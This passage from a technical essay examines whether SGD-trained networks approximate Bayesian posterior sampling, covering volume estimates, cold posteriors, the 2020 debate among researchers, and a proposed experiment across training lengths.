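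At 100% training accuracy, G gives the relative volume of the fits at each test accuracy. It peaks at the test accuracy that Guess and Check would most probably produce. The method adds up the volumes of all functions with the same accuracy, so it cannot detect a shift from common functions to rare ones that are equally accurate.

### When random fits beat trained networks

*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures entropy, the logarithm of parameter volume, at each combination of training loss and test performance for networks with ordinary continuous weights. It combines Wang–Landau sampling with molecular dynamics, which treats the weights as moving particles and the loss as their energy. According to Pakman and colleagues' summary, many of the models had the most volume at a test performance similar to or better than that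 of highly optimised SGD.

Yang and colleagues call this the high-entropy advantage. The journal version of their paper, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), describes it as more pronounced in narrower networks, and Pakman and colleagues note that it disappeared in one example once the network was wide enough. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports an even larger advantage in grokking.

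These results support the volume hypothesis, since most of the parameter volume at low training loss corresponds to networks that generalise well. They also count against exact agreement between SGD and the posterior, because SGD did worse than a typical random fit. A comparison with highly optimised SGD does not by itself show how this difference depends on training length.

Even a network that generalises perfectly may have atypical weights. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks sampled from the high-entropy states with networks trained with AdamW, using modular arithmetic as the task. After both had memorised new, noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75%. The sampled networks also had weight matrices of higher effective rank before and after memorising the noisy data, meaning that they spread their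 activity over more independent directions.

If both kinds of network answered every test question correctly before training continued on different data, they expressed the same function on the test set. P_t(f|S) and P_B(f|S) could then agree completely even if training had reached an unusual part of that function's cell. The difference would affect predictions only once training continued on the different data.

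### How the gap changes with more data

Peleg and Hein used a handful of training images, while Yang and colleagues used much larger training sets. Pakman and colleagues suspected that this difference explained the two studies' opposite results, so they tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Their base network had one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and about 76,000 binary weights. The table gives its test accuracy on handwritten digits in ten classes.

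| Training images | Random fits | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Pakman and colleagues also tested a network with a second convolutional layer and one with twice as many hidden units, and repeated all the experiments on pictures of clothing. Across the six combinations of network and dataset, gradient descent scored 21.2 to 30.2 percentage points higher than random fits with 30 training images, and 5.4 to 13.5 points higher with 600. They conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the amount of data grows.

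The trend is less regular across the six combinations than in the base network alone. SGD's lead over random fits widened in three of the six between 300 and 600 images. Some trained networks also varied a great deal from run to run, with a spread of eight points for SGD on the base network with 300 digits.

The comparison also depends on the measure used. On digits, the gap in percentage points narrowed, perhaps partly because both error rates fell, but the ratio of the error rates rose between 30 and 600 images for all three networks. For the base network, random fits made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio fell for all three networks.

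Trained networks may be no more typical of random fits even when the gap in accuracy is smaller. Pakman and colleagues found that the volume concentrates more sharply around its peak as the training set grows. Near a peak at accuracy Q*, the logarithm of the volume falls by about ½c(Q − Q*)², where c is the curvature of the log-volume curve. If more data halved the gap but quadrupled c, a trained network would lie just as far below the peak in log-volume as before.

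Pakman and colleagues did not vary training length, so their gaps combine the effects of SGD before and after the first fit. They also caution that moderately sized networks with binary weights differ from typical modern ones. Even at this scale, the longest run took 645 hours, with nearly 970 million steps per random walk.

### Posterior sampling and temperature

Another way to avoid the infinite-width approximation is to sample a finite network's posterior over weights. One method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is Langevin dynamics with batch gradients. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) accept in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that this method samples the posterior in principle, but only after unrealistically long runs. A sampler stopped too early can misrepresent the posterior, just as a short training run can misrepresent where training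 leads.

Such samplers usually target a posterior that depends on the loss, and researchers can change how much the data count in it:

p_T(θ|S) ∝ p(θ) e^(−C(θ)/T)

Here p(θ) is the prior density of the weights, C is the summed training loss and T is the temperature. Bayes' rule corresponds to T = 1. A cold posterior has T below 1, which gives the data more weight. The likelihood favours a summed loss of 1 over one of 10 by a factor of 8,000 at T = 1 and about 10^39 at T = 0.1.

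In 2020, Wenzel and co-workers reported that the exact Bayesian posterior (T = 1) predicted worse than both cold posteriors (T < 1) and ordinary SGD. In 2021, Izmailov and co-workers used a far more compute-intensive sampler that processed the full training set at every step. They found that the T = 1 posterior could outperform standard training, and attributed most of the benefit of cold posteriors to data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Both groups averaged predictions over many sampled networks, so their results concern the averaged predictions more than those of a single sampled network.

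Temperature has no effect on P_B, because its likelihood is either 1 or 0, and raising either value to the power 1/T leaves it unchanged. The cold-posterior results therefore do not directly test the form of the Bayesian account that Mingard and colleagues used with cross-entropy. They are more relevant to training after the network first fits the data. Lowering the temperature favours weights with lower loss, as does training for longer. However, SGD need not reproduce the way a cold posterior spreads over the weights.

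### The volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume of nearby weight settings that are equivalent to a single trained network, which they call the local volume. They count a setting as equivalent if its output probabilities are close to the trained network's. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and usually allow an average of at most 0.01 nats over a set of inputs.

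From the trained weights, they pick a random direction u and search for the distance r(u) at which the divergence reaches the limit. For a network with n weights, the volume is then

V = (S_n/n) × the average of r(u)^n over all directions

where S_n is the surface area of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The formula covers only the points that a straight line from the trained network can reach without leaving the permitted region.

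A few long directions can contribute nearly all the volume, and random sampling almost never finds them. For example, an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with a radius of 1 along half its axes and 10 along the other half has 10^500 times the volume of a ball of radius 1. But a typical random direction meets its surface about 1.41 from the centre, which gives an estimated ratio of only 10^148. For a network with millions of weights, the estimate can be too low by millions of orders of magnitude.

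Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. To find these directions in large networks, they use the record of past squared gradients that Adam keeps for each weight. The estimate is still a lower bound in practice. The chance that it exceeds the true volume by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m, so when two versions of the method disagree, the larger estimate is almost certainly more accurate.

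A network's volume can be measured as the probability that randomly drawn starting weights land in its neighbourhood. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, this probability is estimated at about one in 10^360,000,000. Every particular trained network is improbable in this sense, so the figure alone is not evidence against the Bayesian account. The account depends on the network's volume relative to that of other networks that fit the same data.

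Scherlis and Belrose trained two versions of an image network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR10. They "poisoned" one by adding a loss term that rewarded bad predictions on a held-out set. The poisoned network still reached a low training loss but generalised worse than the other. Its local volume was also smaller at the end of training, as the volume hypothesis predicts.

### Local volume during training

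Scherlis and Belrose also repeated the measurement at successive checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training. Of the volume studies, this comes closest to addressing how training length affects a network's probability. Pythia's local volume dropped rapidly at first, then declined smoothly and roughly exponentially. Local volume also tended to fall in the image networks. The poisoned network had a larger volume than the unpoisoned one for much of training, but a smaller one from around 30,000 steps, when its performance on the validation data and on the poison set was also diverging.

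The decline in volume would happen even under perfect Bayesian sampling. A function that fits the training set S can't have a higher prior probability than P(S), and P(S) falls with every example that the network has to fit, so a network's volume should shrink while it is still learning new examples. The decline is evidence that longer training moves networks away from the posterior, towards functions with a lower prior probability, only if it continues after the network has fitted a fixed training set and goes further than the volumes of typical posterior draws would explain.

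Local volume can also fall without any change in the predicted labels, for example when every weight in a homogeneous network doubles. If the n weights started at their typical initial size, doubling them lowers the Gaussian prior density by a factor of e^(1.5n). The local volume would still fall by a factor of about e^(0.8n) if the neighbourhood also doubled in width in every direction, which multiplies its size by 2^n. With 3.4 million weights, that is a fall of more than a million orders of magnitude. Training with cross-entropy keeps enlarging the outputs, so part of any decline in local volume late in training could come from larger weights alone.

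The volume around one solution also differs from P(f), the total volume of a function, because a function's cell can contain many separate pieces and the local estimate covers only part of one. For example, reordering the units within a hidden layer changes the weights but not the function. The digit network of Mingard and colleagues had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, which gives more than 10^5,000 equivalent arrangements. That factor is nearly the same for all functions, so it hardly affects their relative odds. But a function may also have solutions that work differently internally, and their number can vary between functions. A run could move from a large piece of a cell to a small one, which would reduce its local volume without changing P(f).

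The condition for belonging to the neighbourhood is also stricter, because the KL limit requires nearly the same output probabilities, while P(f) requires only the same labels on the test inputs. Scherlis and Belrose say they do not know how close their estimates are to the true local volumes. If the amount by which the estimates fall short changes during training, it will distort the trend, although for Pythia the estimates with and without the improved choice of directions followed parallel paths.

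They also give a formula that separates volume from the influence of training. Let A and B be two regions of weight space with a low training loss, and let μ be the volume of a region under the initial distribution. Then

ln [P_t(A)/P_t(B)] = ln [μ(A)/μ(B)] + ln [D_t(A)/D_t(B)]

P_t(A) is the probability that a run is in region A at time t, and D_t(A) = P_t(A)/μ(A) is the factor by which training has multiplied A's initial probability. At time zero this factor is 1 for both regions, so the last term is zero. If SGD sampled the posterior exactly, the last term would return to zero late in training for any two regions with the same loss. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. They propose the weaker hypothesis that, for suitable regions, the volume term is still larger than the last term at the end of training.

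If region A had a million times the volume of region B but training ended in A only a hundred times as often, the volume term would be 13.8 and the last term −9.2. The larger region would still be more likely, but the volume ratio would overstate the odds by a factor of 10,000. Local volumes measured at successive checkpoints don't determine the last term. Scherlis and Belrose suggest instead measuring the volume of the starting weights that training takes to a given final behaviour. This would give the probability of that behaviour almost exactly, and repeating the measurement for several stopping times would show how the probability changes with training length.

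## What would refute the Bayesian account and what would only adjust it

If the probability of some final behaviour changes as training gets longer, that counts against some versions of the Bayesian account and leaves others standing. "SGD is approximately Bayesian" can mean at least four things:

- Exact equality: P_t(f|S) = P_B(f|S) at every stopping time t.
- Order-of-magnitude agreement: for every reasonably probable function, P_t is within a factor of about ten of P_B.
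- Prior dominance: most of the bias that makes trained networks generalise comes from the prior P(f), and training adds less.
- Modified posterior: some corrected posterior, with a temperature, a margin condition or another prior, describes the optimiser distribution at each training length.

### What each claim rules out

The claim that the optimiser distribution exactly equals P_B is the easiest to refute, and the perceptron is already a counterexample. P_B does not depend on t, so if the optimiser distribution differs between two stopping times by more than sampling noise, it must differ from P_B at at least one of them.

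The claim of order-of-magnitude agreement for probable functions needs a definition of "probable". If it means probable under P_B, the claim excludes a function that half of all training runs find but random sampling almost never does. A fairer version covers every function with a probability of at least 1% under either distribution. If the two probabilities of even one such function differ by more than a factor of ten, and others can replicate the result, the claim is refuted for that training length. When the posterior is so flat that no function reaches 1%, researchers can apply the same test to groups of functions chosen in advance, such as all those that mislabel a particular image.

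Prior dominance is about generalisation, so the test compares three error rates: e_0 for guessing, e_B for random fits and e_t for trained networks. One measure of the prior's share is

(e_0 − e_B) / (e_0 − e_t)

A share below one half would refute the claim that the prior supplies most of the bias, but the verdict can depend on the scale used to measure error, so the claim has to specify one. In Peleg and Hein's comparison on 16 images, guessing gives 50% error, random fits had 17.2% and SGD had 3.7%. The prior's share of the reduction in error is 71% on a linear scale and 41% on a logarithmic scale, which counts each halving of the error equally.

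The table applies these tests to three invented results for a two-class task.

| Hypothetical result | Exact equality | Order-of-magnitude agreement | Prior dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fits have 4% error. Long training raises a function with P_B = 0.20 from 15% of runs to 40%, and the networks' error stays at 4%. | Refuted | Survives | Survives |
| Random fits have 4% error. Long training lowers a function with P_B = 0.10 from 8% of runs to 0.2%, and the networks' error falls to 3%. | Refuted | Refuted | Survives |
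| Random fits have 45% error. Trained networks have 40% at first fit and 2% after long training. | Refuted | Depends on the individual functions | Refuted |

The modified-posterior claim has no column because the verdict depends on when someone proposed the correction.

Defenders of the account also have to state which training lengths it covers. Suppose random fits have 4% error, and trained networks have 45% error at first fit and 4% after a million steps, when their distribution matches P_B. Exact equality fails at first fit, which would refute the account if its defenders had limited it to networks stopped there, but not if they had limited it to long runs.

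### The 2020 exchange

People who discussed *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian* disagreed partly because they had different claims in mind. Many of them had learned of the experiments from a blog post, *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the work for an AI safety newsletter, said its title had led him to expect something very different from a claim about volumes. Skalse granted that the wording could mislead. He pointed out that the match with Bayesian sampling holds only for some initialisation distributions and would certainly fail if every weight started at zero.

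John Wentworth, another researcher in the discussion, at first thought the evidence too weak. Many of the plots showed what he called "awfully large divergence from equality", and he found no statistical measure of fit. He thought the correlation was strong enough to show that the architecture contributes a bias, but that it did not rule out a bias from SGD as well. To rule that out, the researchers would have to show that little bias remained after accounting for P_B.

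After hearing from Mingard and reading the full paper, Wentworth made a rough estimate that changed his mind. Functions with a posterior probability above about 10^(−10) typically had an error of around 5%, and SGD mostly chose functions above that level. If SGD added no bias, its error should also be around 5%, which it was. He concluded that the prior supplies the vast majority of the bias, but accepted that he could not rule out a small contribution from SGD with this estimate.

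The estimate is good evidence for prior dominance, because guessing would give 50% error. It is weak evidence for the other claims, since two samplers can have the same error and rarely choose the same function. Agreement that the error is "on the order of 5%" is also too coarse to detect a change from 6% to 4% with longer training.

In a later review of the post, Wentworth made the stronger claim that optimised weights are distributed roughly in proportion to their prior density. The experiments do not support this claim because they counted functions, not weights.

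Skalse held that SGD definitely contributes to the bias, and that training length, step size and batch size all affect it, but that these effects are small compared with that of the parameter-function map. One of his reasons is that Gaussian processes also generalise. A method flexible enough to fit almost anything should by default generalise badly, so it would be odd if two such methods generalised well, and largely agreed, for unrelated reasons. This supports a common cause for generalisation, but it does not bear on how far a network moves after fitting its data, because both methods could share that cause and still differ in which of the functions that generalise well they favour.

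Another participant cited the cold-posterior results to object that if SGD works because it is Bayesian, making it more Bayesian should improve it, yet exact sampling from the posterior had given worse predictions than SGD. Skalse replied that SGD could roughly follow the prior and add a further bias towards simple functions. On this view, the prior still mainly determines which functions SGD finds, but SGD does not match the Bayesian posterior exactly.

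Evan Hubinger, the reader who had suggested that SGD might look less like random search the longer it runs, also wondered whether the result would hold at larger scales. He found the agreement hard to reconcile with his own experiments. When later asked for his current view, he called random search a good first-order approximation with clear second-order effects, and said he was still unsure how strong or important those effects were.

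Shah argued that SGD and random sampling cannot have exactly the same outcomes, because random sampling would not show double descent. In double descent, the test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network gets larger or trains for longer. He thought this was compatible with the claim that most of the bias comes from the architecture and the initialisation.

Shah's argument works for training time. P_B gives one expected error for a given network and training set, so it cannot match an error that goes from 10% to 15% to 8% during a run. The mismatch counts against the account only if the rise happens after the network has fitted its data, since P_B makes no prediction before that.

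For network size, the argument is weaker. Skalse thought the Bayesian picture made double descent unsurprising, with limited capacity dominating in small models and the simplicity bias in large ones. Linear regression supports him on the final descent. Suppose someone draws d weights from a Gaussian and keeps only the draws that fit n noisy labels exactly. For independent Gaussian features, label noise of variance σ² adds

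σ² n / (d − n − 1)

to the squared error of the average draw. With 100 examples and σ² = 1, this is 11.1 for 110 weights, 1.0 for 200 and 0.11 for 1,000. Random sampling therefore has an error peak near d = n without any optimiser. It has no counterpart to the part of the curve below d = n, where in general no exact fit exists.

### Three bits out of a hundred

Defenders' main reason for calling SGD's contribution small is a comparison of two ranges. For the most frequent functions, Mingard and colleagues usually found P_t within a factor of ten of P_B, while the posterior itself spans at least thirty orders of magnitude. In bits, where one bit is a factor of two, the comparison is

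log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 against log₂ 10^30 ≈ 99.7

On this count, the optimiser changes about 3% of what the posterior determines.

The argument is sound as an explanation of why networks generalise at all, because a factor of ten in either direction cannot explain why training almost never produces a typical, inaccurate list.

But most of the hundred bits separate functions that nobody expects to see, such as a list with 40 mistakes and one with 60, neither of which will turn up in a million runs. In the main digit experiment, a few tens of functions held 90% of the probability. Choosing among 30 equally likely functions takes 4.9 bits, and a factor of ten is 3.3 bits, about two thirds of that. So a correction that looks negligible against the full range can largely determine which plausible function a network learns.

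Agreement within a factor of ten for each function also allows large differences in the combined probability of a group of functions. Suppose a group has a combined posterior probability of 1/11. If each function in it becomes ten times as likely, the group's probability rises to 10/11, and the combined probability of the remaining functions falls from 10/11 to 1/11, which is also a factor of ten. Every function then agrees to within an order of magnitude, although random sampling chooses the group 9% of the time and training chooses it 91% of the time.

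Changes in rare behaviour are harder to detect because they hardly affect the plots. Suppose one function has a posterior probability of 1 in 10,000 and long training makes it ten times likelier. In 10,000 runs it would appear about ten times instead of once. On a logarithmic plot of 900 functions with a correlation of 0.95 and a typical spread of a factor of ten, moving one point by a factor of ten changes the correlation by less than 0.001. Someone who looked only at the plot would conclude that training length made no difference. Whether the change matters depends on what the function does in those nine extra runs, not on how large the change is in bits.

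### When a modified posterior explains something

If long training does move networks away from P_B, a defender can propose a different posterior that matches the new distribution. But such a posterior always exists, whatever the new distribution is. Louis (2024), a co-author of the original experiments, notes that P_B varies among the fitting functions only because the prior does. So for any distribution Q over fitting functions, a prior proportional to Q has Q as its posterior.

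Suppose three functions fit the data, with P_B of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and long training produces them in 20%, 20% and 60% of runs. Multiplying their priors by 1/3, 2/3 and 6 reproduces these percentages exactly. Multipliers could be chosen to match any other percentages too, so the match is not evidence. A modified posterior explains a result only if its form was fixed beforehand and some results would have contradicted it.

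Tempering can meet this condition. Some defenders compare the effect of tuning an optimiser's settings to a change in temperature, and on that ground still attribute the outcome to the architecture. Applied to functions, the idea gives

P_β(f|S) ∝ P_B(f|S)^β

with a single adjustable number, β. At β = 2, the three functions would have probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. One ratio between two functions fixes β, and every other ratio is then a prediction. No positive β can reverse the order of two functions, so the invented result of 20%, 20% and 60% refutes this correction.

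The power has to apply to the probabilities of functions rather than weights, because raising a Gaussian weight prior to a power only changes its width. A defender of the Bayesian account would then have to explain why SGD raises the probabilities of functions to a power.

Another test does not require knowing the prior at all. If a prior does not depend on the training data and the likelihood only checks labels, Bayes' rule requires

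P(f | S and x′) = P(f | S, f(x′) = y′)

Here x′ is a new example with correct label y′. Adding x′ to the training set must have the same effect as training without it and discarding the runs that mislabel it. Suppose that without x′, 40% of runs express f and 20% express g, both of which label x′ correctly. Suppose also that 80% of all runs label x′ correctly. After training with x′, 50% of runs (40/80) should express f and 25% (20/80) should express g. If g becomes more common than f, no such prior can account for the result.

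Long training fails this test in the two-weight circle example. The training examples lie at 0 and 90 degrees, and every long run ends at 45 degrees, where the classifier labels an input at −30 degrees positive and one at −50 degrees negative. Adding the input at −30 degrees to the training set, with the positive label that every run already gives it, shrinks the permitted arc to directions between 0 and 60 degrees. Long runs then end at 30 degrees and label the input at −50 degrees positive. Bayes' rule would leave that label negative, because the added example rules out none of the classifiers that the original runs reached.

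In that case, changing the prior cannot rescue the account, but changing the likelihood might. A margin-based posterior keeps only the random draws whose normalised margin reaches some threshold γ. If researchers set γ to the margin that trained networks have at time t, they have no free parameter left to adjust afterwards. This works in the circle example, where a threshold close to the largest possible margin leaves only directions near 45 degrees, or near 30 degrees once the third example is added to the training set. It is not known whether this works in a deep network. If it does not, that would count against this version of the account.

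### An experiment with several stopping times

A decisive experiment needs a posterior for the same finite network that SGD trains. The small network with seven binary inputs is a suitable start, because Mingard and colleagues have already sampled its posterior with ten billion random draws. The slides *Loss Landscapes are all you need* (2023) estimate volume from the number of guesses before one succeeds, and the same count shows whether a task is affordable. If one draw in 100,000 fits the training set, ten billion draws give about 100,000 samples from P_B. The steps could be as follows:

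1. Choose several target functions, including some with a few wrong training labels, so that the posterior is not concentrated on one or two functions.
2. Draw random weights from the initialisation distribution and keep every draw that fits. Record its labels on the 96 inputs outside the training set, and its margin.
3. Train 100,000 networks from the same distribution with plain SGD. Record the same quantities at the first fit and after 10, 100 and 1,000 times as many steps.
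4. Calculate the distance between the two distributions at each stopping time.

The stopping times grow by factors of ten because margins can grow with the logarithm of training time, so evenly spaced checkpoints would waste most of the measurements. A suitable distance is the total variation distance,

D(t) = ½ Σ_f |P_t(f|S) − P_B(f|S)|

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any group of functions. In the example with 1/11 and 10/11, it is 0.82, although no function's probability differs between the two distributions by more than a factor of ten. Two finite samples from the same distribution also differ, so the baseline is the distance between two separate posterior samples of the same sizes as those being compared.

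A change in rare functions may still not show up in D(t), so the researchers should also report how much of P_t falls on functions whose P_B is below 1 in 10,000. They need to use half of the posterior draws to choose that group and the other half to measure its probability. Otherwise the group would include functions whose counts were low only by chance.

Controls have to separate training length from the settings that usually change with it. The main runs should use no weight decay and a constant learning rate, because a falling learning rate can stop the weights from changing and look like convergence. A second set would add weight decay, and a third would halve the learning rate and double the number of steps. If the change depends on how far the gradient moves the weights in total, halving the rate should make little difference when runs are compared at the same product of learning rate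 and steps. Drift caused by batch noise should slow at the lower rate and disappear with full batches, whereas margin growth should continue. High-precision arithmetic would keep rounding from ending the run early.

The researchers could also test prior dominance by changing the initialisation so that the prior becomes much flatter, as it does in some deep tanh networks, and repeating the procedure. If long-trained networks then generalised as well as before while random fits did not, the bias in that case would have come from training.

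The researchers would publish their corrections and the thresholds for each claim before looking at the long runs. They could estimate β on half of the target functions and test it on the rest, and take γ from the measured margins. Suppose the distance D(t) then rose from 0.1 at the first fit to 0.6 after a thousand times as many steps. If the margin-based posterior stayed at the baseline distance throughout, longer training would have changed the account's numbers as a Bayesian rule predicts. If none of the published corrections reduced the distance on new targets, the modified posteriors would have failed for long training on this task, even if someone could later construct a prior that fit the results.

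A network with seven inputs cannot settle Hubinger's doubt about scale. Repeating the experiment with wider networks and more training examples would show whether D(t) at a fixed multiple of the fitting time grows or shrinks. Guess and Check soon takes too much compute at that scale, and the margin condition makes suitable draws even rarer. Larger networks would need a method such as Wang–Landau sampling, adapted to record individual functions as well as accuracies.
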